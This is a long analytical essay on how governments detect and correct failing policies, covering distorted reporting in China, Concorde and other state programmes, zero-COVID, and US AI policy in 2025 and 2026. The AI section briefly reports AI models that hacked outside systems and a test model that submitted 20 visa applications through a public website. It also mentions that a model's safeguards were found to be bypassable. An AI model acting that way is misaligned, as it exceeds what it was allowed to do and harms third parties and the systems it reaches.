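By this estimate, the costs are almost five times the benefits. Luo and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers only effects that come through local fit. It leaves out the value of national security, which is one of Beijing's main reasons for supporting AI and chips. They found that central policies favour strategic industries, but the poorer fit remained after they accounted for those industries. A chip factory in an unsuitable city could still be worthwhile if it kept China supplied during an embargo. A data centre there would be harder to justify when a better site was available.

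The poor fit does not necessarily mean that Beijing lacks information. Luo and colleagues note that Beijing knows much more about local conditions than it used to. A local official may know that an industry is wrong for the city, and may even expect Beijing to know it, but still adopt the policy to show loyalty. This could also make later errors harder to detect, because if every prefecture adopts the same version of an AI policy, no neighbouring city is trying something that might work better.

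### How rulers get round their own officials

Chinese leaders have long understood that officials mislead them. Jie Gao's 2016 article *Bypass the Lying Mouths* describes how the Communist Party deals with the problem. Pan and Chen describe surprise visits by central leaders to local governments, and apps that let citizens report corruption directly to the centre. Beijing has also placed the statistics bureau under its own chain of command, but local party leaders control the careers of local propaganda officials.

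Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) gives a more favourable account of such regimes than the dictator's dilemma suggests. It uses archives from communist Europe and China to show how leaders combined reports from the security services, the party and internal journalism with citizens' complaints. Complaints are especially useful because people volunteer them. People stop complaining when they no longer expect an answer, so a sudden drop in complaints is a warning sign. The leaked emails show, however, that officials often sort the complaints before leaders see them.

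These channels, too, probably work best for things that are easy to count. To find out whether a research programme has produced anything useful, an inspector may have to ask the people who run it.

Officials in democracies distort reports too. Wallace took the phrase "juking the stats" from *The Wire*, an American television series in which police reclassify robberies as lesser crimes. In 2014 the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, reported that new patients waited an average of 24 days for a first appointment. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found an average of 115 days in a sample of patients. At least 1,700 veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

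National governments in democracies may do the same with growth figures. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to look for exaggerated growth and found that support for governments rose after they overstated it. An overstatement of around 1% was associated with a 0.5% increase in the share of people intending to vote for the incumbent.

Democratic officials therefore have similar reasons to lie, but they are more likely to be caught. The Phoenix scandal broke after a doctor spoke to journalists, and the minister responsible resigned within weeks. Wallace argues that elections and a free press make exposure more likely and more damaging. Martinez's results fit this argument, since autocracies with weaker checks exaggerated more.

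### Whether AI gives rulers better information

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could remove one of the main weaknesses of centralised rule. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered more information in one place than anyone could process. AI can process that much information and improves with more data, so centralisation might even become an advantage.

The leaked emails partly support this view. Most of the complaints that the prefecture withheld from its superiors were publicly available, but nobody at the province was reading them. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that people would need 2,080 hours to identify three years of Chinese strikes from posts on the social media platform Weibo. A current language model could do that work quickly and cheaply. Pan and Chen also cite evidence that posts about particular officials' corruption predicted which officials the central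 government later charged. Prefectures would find it harder to mislead a province that used AI to read complaints directly.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Wallace took the opposite view in *Spirals of Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2022. They argued that AI in an autocracy learns from data already distorted by censorship, fear and the regime's own past decisions. Officials then act on its distorted recommendations, and the results go into the next round of data. In a democracy, voters and journalists can interrupt this loop, although AI can do other damage there, such as increasing polarisation.

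Suppose a ministry trains a model to choose sites for computing centres, using local reports of how busy the existing ones are. If officials have inflated those figures, the model will recommend more centres in the same kinds of places. Local officials then have more idle servers to hide, so they inflate their reports again. The minister may trust the model's recommendation more than a subordinate's advice because the model seems neutral.

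In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a related argument about surveillance. Any system that predicts threats needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Better software can reduce both missed opponents and false alarms, but someone still has to decide how many of one to accept to reduce the other.

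The problem is worst when threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches almost all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police can either investigate everyone flagged and cause resentment, or ignore most of the alarms.

This arithmetic is much less of a problem when looking for failing programmes, because they are not rare. If 30 out of 100 programmes are failing and a model classifies 90% of each group correctly, it flags 27 failing programmes and 7 sound ones. About four in five flags are then correct, which would be very useful to a finance ministry. The threshold still matters, since a low one would interrupt more sound programmes, but reviewing seven sound programmes by mistake does far less harm than arresting thousands of innocent people.

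Their point about data applies more directly to AI strategies. Local officials who want to show that an area is stable may hide incidents, while those under pressure to look vigilant may exaggerate threats. Officials can also interfere with a system's output. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. A central leader looking at the health data would have seen an infection risk instead of a bank run.

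Whether AI improves a ruler's information depends largely on where its data comes from. A model that summarises reports from local governments can't recover what those reports leave out. One that uses satellite images, power meters or public complaints has a better chance, because the officials it is checking don't produce the data. That advantage may shrink once officials know which measurements matter. If Beijing judged computing centres by their power use, a manager could run pointless calculations on idle servers to raise it.

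## Case histories of state programmes that continued, stopped or reversed

Accurate reports do not guarantee that leaders will change course. In September 1970 Britain's cabinet secretary warned ministers that the country would not recover any further spending on Concorde, the supersonic airliner it was building with France, even on the most favourable assumptions. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* shows from cabinet papers how the government kept funding it anyway. In March 1971 the US Congress ended an American supersonic programme that had much the same faults.

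The histories of these and other state programmes are detailed enough to at least roughly compare how quickly governments learned of an error and acted on it, and how large and lasting the change was.

### Concorde and the treaty nobody could leave

Britain and France signed their agreement to build a supersonic airliner on 29 November 1962. The text, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), has seven short articles that split the work, spending and proceeds equally but include no cost limit or exit clause. According to Myddelton's *They Meant Well* (2007), both finance ministries objected to the missing exit clause. Julian Amery, Britain's aviation minister, insisted on leaving it out because he feared that the French would withdraw, but within two years Britain wanted to leave.

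A written answer in Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament, gives the joint estimates of development cost.

| Date of estimate | In the money of the time | In 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
| End of 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

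Adjusted for inflation, the estimate rose about three and a half times. Roughly three-quarters of that increase had appeared by January 1970, so ministers had plenty of warning.

Labour took office in October 1964 and decided to withdraw from Concorde, the supersonic airliner Britain was developing with France. The French threatened to sue, and the government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might owe £200 million, more than the project's original budget. *A Treaty too Far*, by Johnman and Lynch, describes how ministers came to argue that cancelling would cost more than continuing. The government gave in early in 1965. Roy Jenkins, the minister who had taken the news to Paris, later heard strong hints that the French had been about to give up and would not have gone to court.

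By March 1969 the attorney general put the chance of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), on the British government's history blog. Tony Benn, the technology minister, advised waiting. He reminded colleagues that 16,000 people were building Concorde, half of them in Bristol, where he was an MP.

The Conservatives under Edward Heath won the 1970 election and had to decide whether to continue with Concorde. Their attorney general put the possible damages if Britain withdrew at between £40 million and £230 million. Heath also wanted French support for Britain's entry into the European Economic Community. His cabinet postponed the decision in July 1970, in September and again in March 1971, each time to wait for more information, although Sakade finds that ministers did not expect the information to change their view. In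 December 1971 they gave up on the reviews and declared full support. The project had continued even though the government had been reviewing it every six months since the mid-1960s.

In January 1973 Pan Am dropped its options to buy Concorde and other airlines followed, leaving only the British and French state airlines as customers. Labour returned to power in March 1974, and Benn published figures that earlier governments had kept secret. According to Hansard for 18 March, stopping at once would cost Britain £80 million over four years. Finishing the 16 aircraft already authorised would cost £205 million to £245 million, including what state-owned British Airways would pay for its planes.

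Stopping would therefore have saved at least £125 million, before any damages to France. British Airways also expected to lose £110 million over ten years by flying the aircraft, which raises the saving to about £235 million. The highest 1970 estimate of damages comes to roughly £315 million in 1974 money. On these rough figures, continuing was cheaper only if Britain had at least a 75% or so chance of losing a case of that size. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than leaving would have. That seems right, though ministers also had to consider relations with France, which are harder to value in money.

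In July 1974 Britain and France agreed to build 16 Concordes and commit to no more. France had wanted 19. The correction lasted, but it came late, when Britain's share of the cost had already reached about £880 million, according to Hansard for 29 July.

British governments considered leaving the Concorde project at least four times, and French governments at least three. *They Meant Well* notes that the two never did so at the same time. If they had, they could have cancelled Concorde by agreement, without either owing the other damages.

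### The American supersonic transport

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, a day after Pan Am took options on Concorde. He promised Congress that the government's share would never exceed $750 million, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. He also named three dangers that might justify redirecting or ending the project: engineers might not solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not pay, or the public might not tolerate the sonic boom, the loud bang people hear along the whole path of a supersonic flight.

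*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), concludes that all three had happened by 1969. The design weight had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. Because heavier aircraft make stronger booms, the expected boom now exceeded the level that Kennedy's proposal had compared to close thunder. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, all weaker than the one now expected. More than a quarter of the residents it polled could not say they would learn to live with them.

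Kennedy's conditions were an early attempt at a trigger, but nobody outside the programme had the job of enforcing them. The FAA both promoted the aircraft and checked its progress. Whenever Boeing, the contractor, missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one.

President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and an outside panel under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it that September, saying he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential.

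That left Congress, which had to approve the money each year. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) traces the attempts to cut off the funding.

| Vote on removing all or nearly all funds | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, October 1967 | 19 | 54 |
| Senate, December 1969 | 22 | 58 |
| Senate, December 1970 | 52 | 41 |
| House, March 1971 | 217 | 203 |

The Senate then voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to the roll-call database Voteview. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

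New information does not explain the swing between 1969 and 1970. Representative Henry Reuss had forced the release of one of Nixon's two reviews before the December 1969 vote, and it made almost no difference. Both senators from Washington state, where Boeing was based, chaired powerful committees and could reward or punish their colleagues.

In 1970 the administration asked Congress for $290 million for the supersonic airliner, about three times the previous year's request, in an election year when environmental protection had become a national issue. The physicist William Shurcliff ran a league against the sonic boom from home in his spare time. Garwin told Congress that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. When the transport department sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states would receive, the economist George Eads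 drew his own, showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

Supporters argued that stopping would waste the money already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that by this logic the case for continuing would be even stronger after wasting another billion. A new House rule put each member's vote on the record, so members could no longer support the aircraft quietly while claiming to oppose it. Bell later surveyed members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental objections alone would have been enough to stop the programme.

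Congress nearly reversed the decision in May 1971, when the House voted to spend $85 million set aside for closing down the programme on developing it further. The Senate removed the provision.

The American critics sat in Congress, where they controlled the money and did not owe their jobs to the president, while the British doubters sat in the cabinet, and governments hid the figures from Parliament until 1974. The Americans could also leave more easily because they had no treaty partner to compensate. But the comparison is imperfect because Britain and France were much closer to having a finished aircraft. Concorde had been flying for two years when Congress stopped the American programme, which had not yet flown a prototype.

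### When Congress keeps projects alive

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, covers six American programmes to develop commercial technology with public money: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor (which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses), solar cells and synthetic fuel from coal. Cohen and Noll judged four of them almost complete failures. Congress and the White House persisted with bad programmes, but ended the satellite programme, which had succeeded, and heavily cut the solar programme, which had made good progress.

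Cohen and Noll trace much of this to where the money is spent. Early research is cheap and employs few people, so few legislators care whether it continues. Building a full-scale plant or aircraft brings contracts to many districts, which gives their legislators a reason to defend the project. Engineers often discover what the technology will really cost at this same stage, so political support can be strongest just as evidence against the project emerges.

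In the case of the breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, the president opposed the project and Congress protected it, the reverse of the supersonic case. President Carter tried to stop it in 1977, partly because he feared that its plutonium would help nuclear weapons to spread. The cost estimate had risen several times over, and cheap uranium had weakened the case for building it. Congress kept funding the project for six more years, with help from Howard Baker, a Tennessee senator who became majority leader. It ended the funding in October 1983, after the government had spent more than $1.5 billion, and the reactor was never built.

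A separate body that controls the budget can thus correct a president's error or prolong one. In both cases the project ended only after its cost became a national issue, which made it harder for a few well-placed legislators to trade favours for votes.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year AI programme in 1982 to make Japan a leader in computing instead of a follower of American designs. Its planners expected future computers to reason with large stores of knowledge, and set up a research institute in Tokyo with Japanese computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

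The project relied on one technical approach, logic programming. A programmer gives the computer facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. The planners thought many processors could work on different parts of a proof at once. They aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion inference steps a second, compared with about 100,000 on a typical workstation at the time.

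Both parts of this plan ran into trouble. An ordinary logic program can go back and try another route when it reaches a dead end, but the parallel languages that the institute adopted made the computer commit to one route, which removed much of the appeal of using logic. Ordinary processors also improved so quickly that cheap general-purpose machines overtook each specialised one soon after engineers built it. This was becoming clear by the later 1980s.

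The institute moved from running an existing logic language on parallel machines to designing a new family of languages for them, but it never abandoned logic programming or special hardware. It met some of its technical goals, took an extra year to finish, and produced no computer that customers wanted.

Outside experts praised Japan's Fifth Generation project, although it fared less well in the market. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its use of logic to design machines and software together, and its gains from parallel computing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the original plan, which had brought Japan's experts together to agree on a direction. Both worked in related fields, so they may have valued the research more than a finance ministry would. A 1992 New York Times article,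 quoted by Watkins, reported that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

Persisting with the project was not very expensive. In a typical year it spent less than 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research, so companies could pursue other designs at the same time. Because the project had a fixed term, the ministry also did not have to declare it a failure. The ministry let the programme expire and funded a successor, Real World Computing, with different technical aims.

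The United States, Britain and the European Community all started large computing programmes in response, which made Japan's bet look better than it was.

### How China left zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy aimed to stop every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. It kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021, and state media credited Xi Jinping with commanding it personally. Then the much more infectious Omicron variant arrived.

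The warning signs were public in the first half of 2022. Omicron killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong early that year, mostly older people who were not fully vaccinated. Shanghai, a city of 25 million, spent roughly two months in lockdown that spring. In May, Cai and colleagues at Fudan University and elsewhere estimated in *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (2022) that an uncontrolled wave could kill 1.55 million people. They also found that vaccinating older people, supplying antiviral drugs and keeping some restrictions could prevent hospitals from being overwhelmed.

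Beijing therefore had both a forecast and a plan for ending zero-COVID safely, whereas during the Great Leap Forward false harvest reports had hidden much of the problem from the leadership, at least at first. In May 2022 China's top leaders ordered officials to fight anyone who doubted or distorted the policy, and Xi defended it again at the party congress in October.

China's government eased some of its zero-Covid rules on 11 November 2022. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, which had long been under restrictions, and many people in China believed that barriers had slowed the victims' escape. Protests followed in several large cities. On 7 December the government ended most mass testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home. A month later it reopened the borders.

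Nobody outside the leadership knows how much the protests mattered. Cases had reached record levels before the protests began, local governments were running out of money for testing, and officials may already have lost control of the virus. The reversal could have been a concession to the protesters, a planned exit that the leaders brought forward, or an admission that the policy no longer worked.

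China was not ready to end its zero-COVID policy. In late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and pharmacies soon ran out of fever medicine. The government reported about 60,000 COVID deaths in hospitals over the first five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated 1.87 million extra deaths among people over 30 in December and January, with a range of 0.7 million to 4.4 million, by extrapolating from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches. Even the low end is more than ten times the official count, though that count covered only hospitals and a shorter period.

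Australia and New Zealand also tried to eliminate the virus, but gave up that goal in the second half of 2021, as they vaccinated most of their adults. When the virus spread, they had far fewer deaths per person than China. China's leaders abandoned the policy less than four weeks after easing the rules, but they had not prepared in the seven months since the Fudan warning. The speed of the change probably made the outbreak worse, because people caught the virus faster than hospitals could treat them.

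The change of policy has lasted, but the leadership publicly claimed success, declaring a decisive victory over the epidemic in February 2023. A leader who controls the press can reverse a policy without admitting that it failed. That makes a reversal easier once the leader wants one, but it gives officials little reason to examine why it came so late.

### Airbus, which Britain left too early

In April 1969, the month of Concorde's first flight from Britain, the British government withdrew from a second joint aircraft project, the A300, a large subsonic jet that became the first Airbus. France and West Germany carried on. Britain's decision was defensible, since the aircraft had no firm orders and its costs were uncertain. Bell reports that American critics of the supersonic transport were also sceptical, arguing in the debates of 1970 and 1971 that nobody could be sure European subsonic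 jets would compete with American ones.

Airbus's A300 entered service in 1974 and sold so badly over the next three years that finished aircraft stood without buyers in Toulouse. A rule to stop any airliner that still lacked customers after two years in service would have ended the programme. Then Eastern Airlines, a large American airline, tried four A300s on very generous terms and ordered 23 in 1978. British Aerospace, by then state-owned, joined the consortium the following year. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing, though economists still dispute whether taxpayers got a good return on the subsidies.

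In the mid-1970s Concorde and the A300 both had proud governments behind them and few buyers, but only the A300 could pay for itself if sales grew. According to figures Benn published in 1974, Britain would lose £200 million to £225 million on the production of 16 Concordes and £260 million to £300 million on 35. Even with 100 sales, Britain would have lost money on production and recovered none of the development cost. More sales could pay for the A300 because it was cheap to run per passenger. Ministers could have made this comparison at the time by asking whether each programme would be worth finishing if the optimists were right.

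### Comparing the delays

The dates in this table are approximate, because "strong evidence" is a matter of judgement.

| Programme | Strong evidence reached decision-makers | Main change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (Britain) | September 1970 | Limit of 16 aircraft, July 1974 | Almost 4 years |
| US supersonic transport | Spring 1969 | Full stop, March 1971 | 2 years |
| Clinch River reactor | April 1977 | Full stop, October 1983 | 6½ years |
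| Fifth Generation | Late 1980s | None before its planned end | – |
| Zero-COVID | May 2022 | Full reversal, December 2022 | 7 months |

The centralised system was the fastest, but its delay was probably the most harmful. A year of delay on an aircraft costs money, while a year without vaccinating older people can lead to a great many deaths once the virus spreads. Delays in such different policies are weak evidence of which political system corrects itself better. The comparison with Australia and New Zealand is fairer because all three governments faced the same virus with a similar policy.

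In most of these cases, someone in power knew about the problem well before the change. This fits better with models in which leaders have reasons not to act than with models in which they never hear the news. But historians can most easily study programmes that left detailed files, so these cases may underrepresent programmes whose failings nobody wrote down. Where an official did write a frank memo, part of the difficulty of getting bad news to leaders had already been overcome.

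### Famous failures and hindsight

Writers choose cases because something memorable happened. *They Meant Well* covers six British projects, all chosen because they failed. Such a book can show how governments get stuck with failing projects, but not how often this happens. A programme that a ministry quietly cancels after eight months, at little cost, rarely gets a chapter, so famous cases make governments look worse at correcting themselves than they are.

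Hindsight also makes early doubts look decisive. Two weeks before Britain signed the Concorde treaty, the aviation veteran Lord Brabazon correctly warned the House of Lords about the aircraft's cost, its noise and how little time passengers would save. But by 1967 airlines held 74 options to buy Concorde, and a year later its British manufacturer still predicted at least 200 sales. A minister at the time had to weigh Brabazon's warning against those figures.

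Suppose that 30 out of 100 programmes fail, and that critics give serious early warnings about 90% of the failures and 60% of the successes. A historian who studies only the failures will find warnings in 27 of the 30 and may conclude that the government should have listened. But critics also warned about 42 programmes that succeeded. Only 39% of the 69 programmes with warnings failed, so a government that cancelled all 69 would have stopped more successes than failures.

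Later accounts can also exaggerate how wrong an estimate was. *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* gives an original estimate of £70 million and a final cost of more than £1.3 billion, an increase of almost nineteen times. The Engineer's *This week in 1962 supersonic civil air travel* gives a similar early figure, £75 million to £80 million, as the cost to Britain alone. The £1.3 billion figure probably covers both Britain and France and includes years of high inflation. In Parliament's constant-price figures, development costs still increased about three and a half times.

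## How the United States and the European Union changed AI policy, 2025 to 2026

The record of recent AI policy already shows roughly what governments learned and how soon they acted, though nobody can yet judge that policy with the hindsight historians have about Concorde. The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal checks on AI models, but by the summer of 2026 it was deciding which customers could use the newest models. Over the same period, the European Union (EU) postponed the most demanding part of its AI law.

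### From deregulation to review before release

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training the largest models to share some safety test results with the government, as Goldman recounts in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). Biden also created an AI Safety Institute to evaluate models. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to Klare, directed officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented a hands-off approach to companies as the way to beat China.

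But the administration kept the institute open. It renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and let it keep testing models. So when a worrying model appeared, the government still had an office that could test it.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began over military contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic challenged him in court.

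In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

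In early May CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order that would allow models to be released only after being "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

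The order that the White House planned to issue on 21 May was milder and only asked developers to share their models voluntarily. Technology executives were due to attend the signing, but Trump cancelled it at the last minute, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar but still advised him, got involved before the cancellation. Trump was not keen on the draft either.

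On 2 June Trump signed a version called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Its text is nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, as Pompilio notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main difference is that the signed order gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, while the draft gave it 90. Taking part remained voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

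Some officials had wanted the review to be mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, and the final text contains one. The officials who wanted a mandatory review may have lost little by this because, according to Just Security, Trump could not have created a licensing system without a law authorising it.

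Four days later Trump signed a security memorandum about the government's use of AI. He told national security agencies to adopt AI faster but test systems rigorously, and he banned the use of AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. The memorandum also let agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. This provision has more to do with the quarrel over Claude than with any danger from Mythos.

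### How the government held back particular models

Before the voluntary system was running, the administration took the much more forceful step of imposing export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had warned officials that it had found a way around the models' safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him that the controls were coming and would bar foreign nationals from using the models. Amodei realised that he would have to take both offline and called back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

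Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to prove that it had fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the first changes were not good enough. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July the two models became available again to more users.

The White House then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default", as O'Brien reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

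The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. Critics saw it much as the left-leaning Center for American Progress did in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

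The administration seems to have changed its position on testing by foreign governments that same week. It had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed this decision. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies commented at first. Without a stated reason, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had decided that the request was harmful or were doing an ally a favour.

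By then a run of safety failures, including OpenAI models that hacked outside systems, had renewed the pressure on the White House. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it relies on the companies to police themselves, as Basu explains in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump also ordered the government that day to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, which changed only the wording.

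On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The next day the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took a firmer step by requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents. Its statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). When the task force formally met a week later, it commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December it gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

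### What explains the American change

The dates fit the idea that new information changed officials' minds. CAISI announced its agreements about a month after Mythos, and the incident rule came one day after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Hassett named Mythos as the reason for the order he was working on. The administration had no obvious political reason to act on those dates.

New information doesn't fully explain the change in policy. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness that Amazon had found, yet only Anthropic had to withdraw its models. A senior official justified the export controls by citing the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials may have been more willing to believe the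 worst of Anthropic after the fight over military contracts. The political mood was also changing before Mythos. Klare quotes a campaigner for AI safeguards who said in February that the "political winds have shifted".

Public opinion and the coming election are a weaker explanation. CSIS reports that Americans overwhelmingly want the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slows innovation. Yet Trump weakened the order between May and June, whereas a president trying to win over those voters would have made it stricter. On 14 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

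The December deadline for auditors could be a response to voters, since it was set after the president's party lost the midterms. But it may just be the accord taking effect, because the companies had already accepted outside evaluators in September.

CSIS argued that the June order was mostly presentation and that concern about Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach. Review was voluntary, and most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. This assessment of the order is convincing, but as a description of the whole policy it was out of date within two weeks, when the Commerce Department forced two models offline.

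The administration's actions changed more than its words. The order described review as voluntary while officials were keeping OpenAI's new model from most of the company's customers. A government that wants to look responsive usually does the opposite, announcing strict rules and enforcing them loosely. The September accord fits the CSIS reading better, since it had grand language and no means of enforcement.

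Rivalry with China and the industry's access to Trump limited what he put in writing. He cancelled the May order because he wanted to protect competitiveness, and Sacks won the shorter review period. In late June Sacks tried the same argument against the restrictions on new models. He reminded Trump that the president had declared a race a year earlier and that the way to win was to favour innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," Sacks wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

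This objection is the closest thing to an audience cost in the American record, because an ally tried to hold a leader to a public commitment. It did not work, at least not right away, and OpenAI still released GPT-5.6 in stages. The objection also came from the technology industry's side of Trump's coalition, whereas most of the survey experiments studied voters.

People used the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Experts expected other companies, including some in China, to match Mythos soon, which made American cyber defence more urgent. But senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that unpredictable access to American models would drive customers and allies to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June controls. Knowing that a leader wants to beat China is therefore not enough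 to predict which AI policy they will choose.

New information best explains when the administration acted. Lobbying and the fear of losing the AI race better explain why its written rules stayed voluntary. The election explains little of what happened before November.

Officials never said the 2025 policy had been a mistake. The June order opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. Hassett said the country could lead in AI "and be safe at the same time". Sacks blamed Anthropic, saying Amodei had come to Washington and announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Officials presented the change as a response to new facts, the excuse that worked best in the survey experiments on leaders who back down.

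The change still counts as a course correction by the definition used here, because the government began to act differently after evidence showed that leaving developers alone could endanger banks and other critical systems. The administration kept its goal of dominance and changed only its means, so Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, overstated the change when she called it "a 180".

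The correction was also easier because CAISI already existed. If the administration had closed Biden's institute in 2025, it would have had to recruit testers during the Mythos scare.

### What Congress and voters can still change

Several AI safety bills were before Congress in September 2026, but none had enough support to pass. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which many safety advocates and some Democrats disliked. Other bipartisan bills would have created a federal testing programme or required a "kill switch" in powerful models. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, as reported in CBS News' *As AI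 rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion over the following days, which suggests that many investors expected the result to affect AI companies.

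Before the new Congress had even met, members had proposed stricter bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three:

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce could block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before every release |
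| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but with no binding safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, a big change from September. But most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and the administration went from cancelling an order to holding back models in far less time than that.

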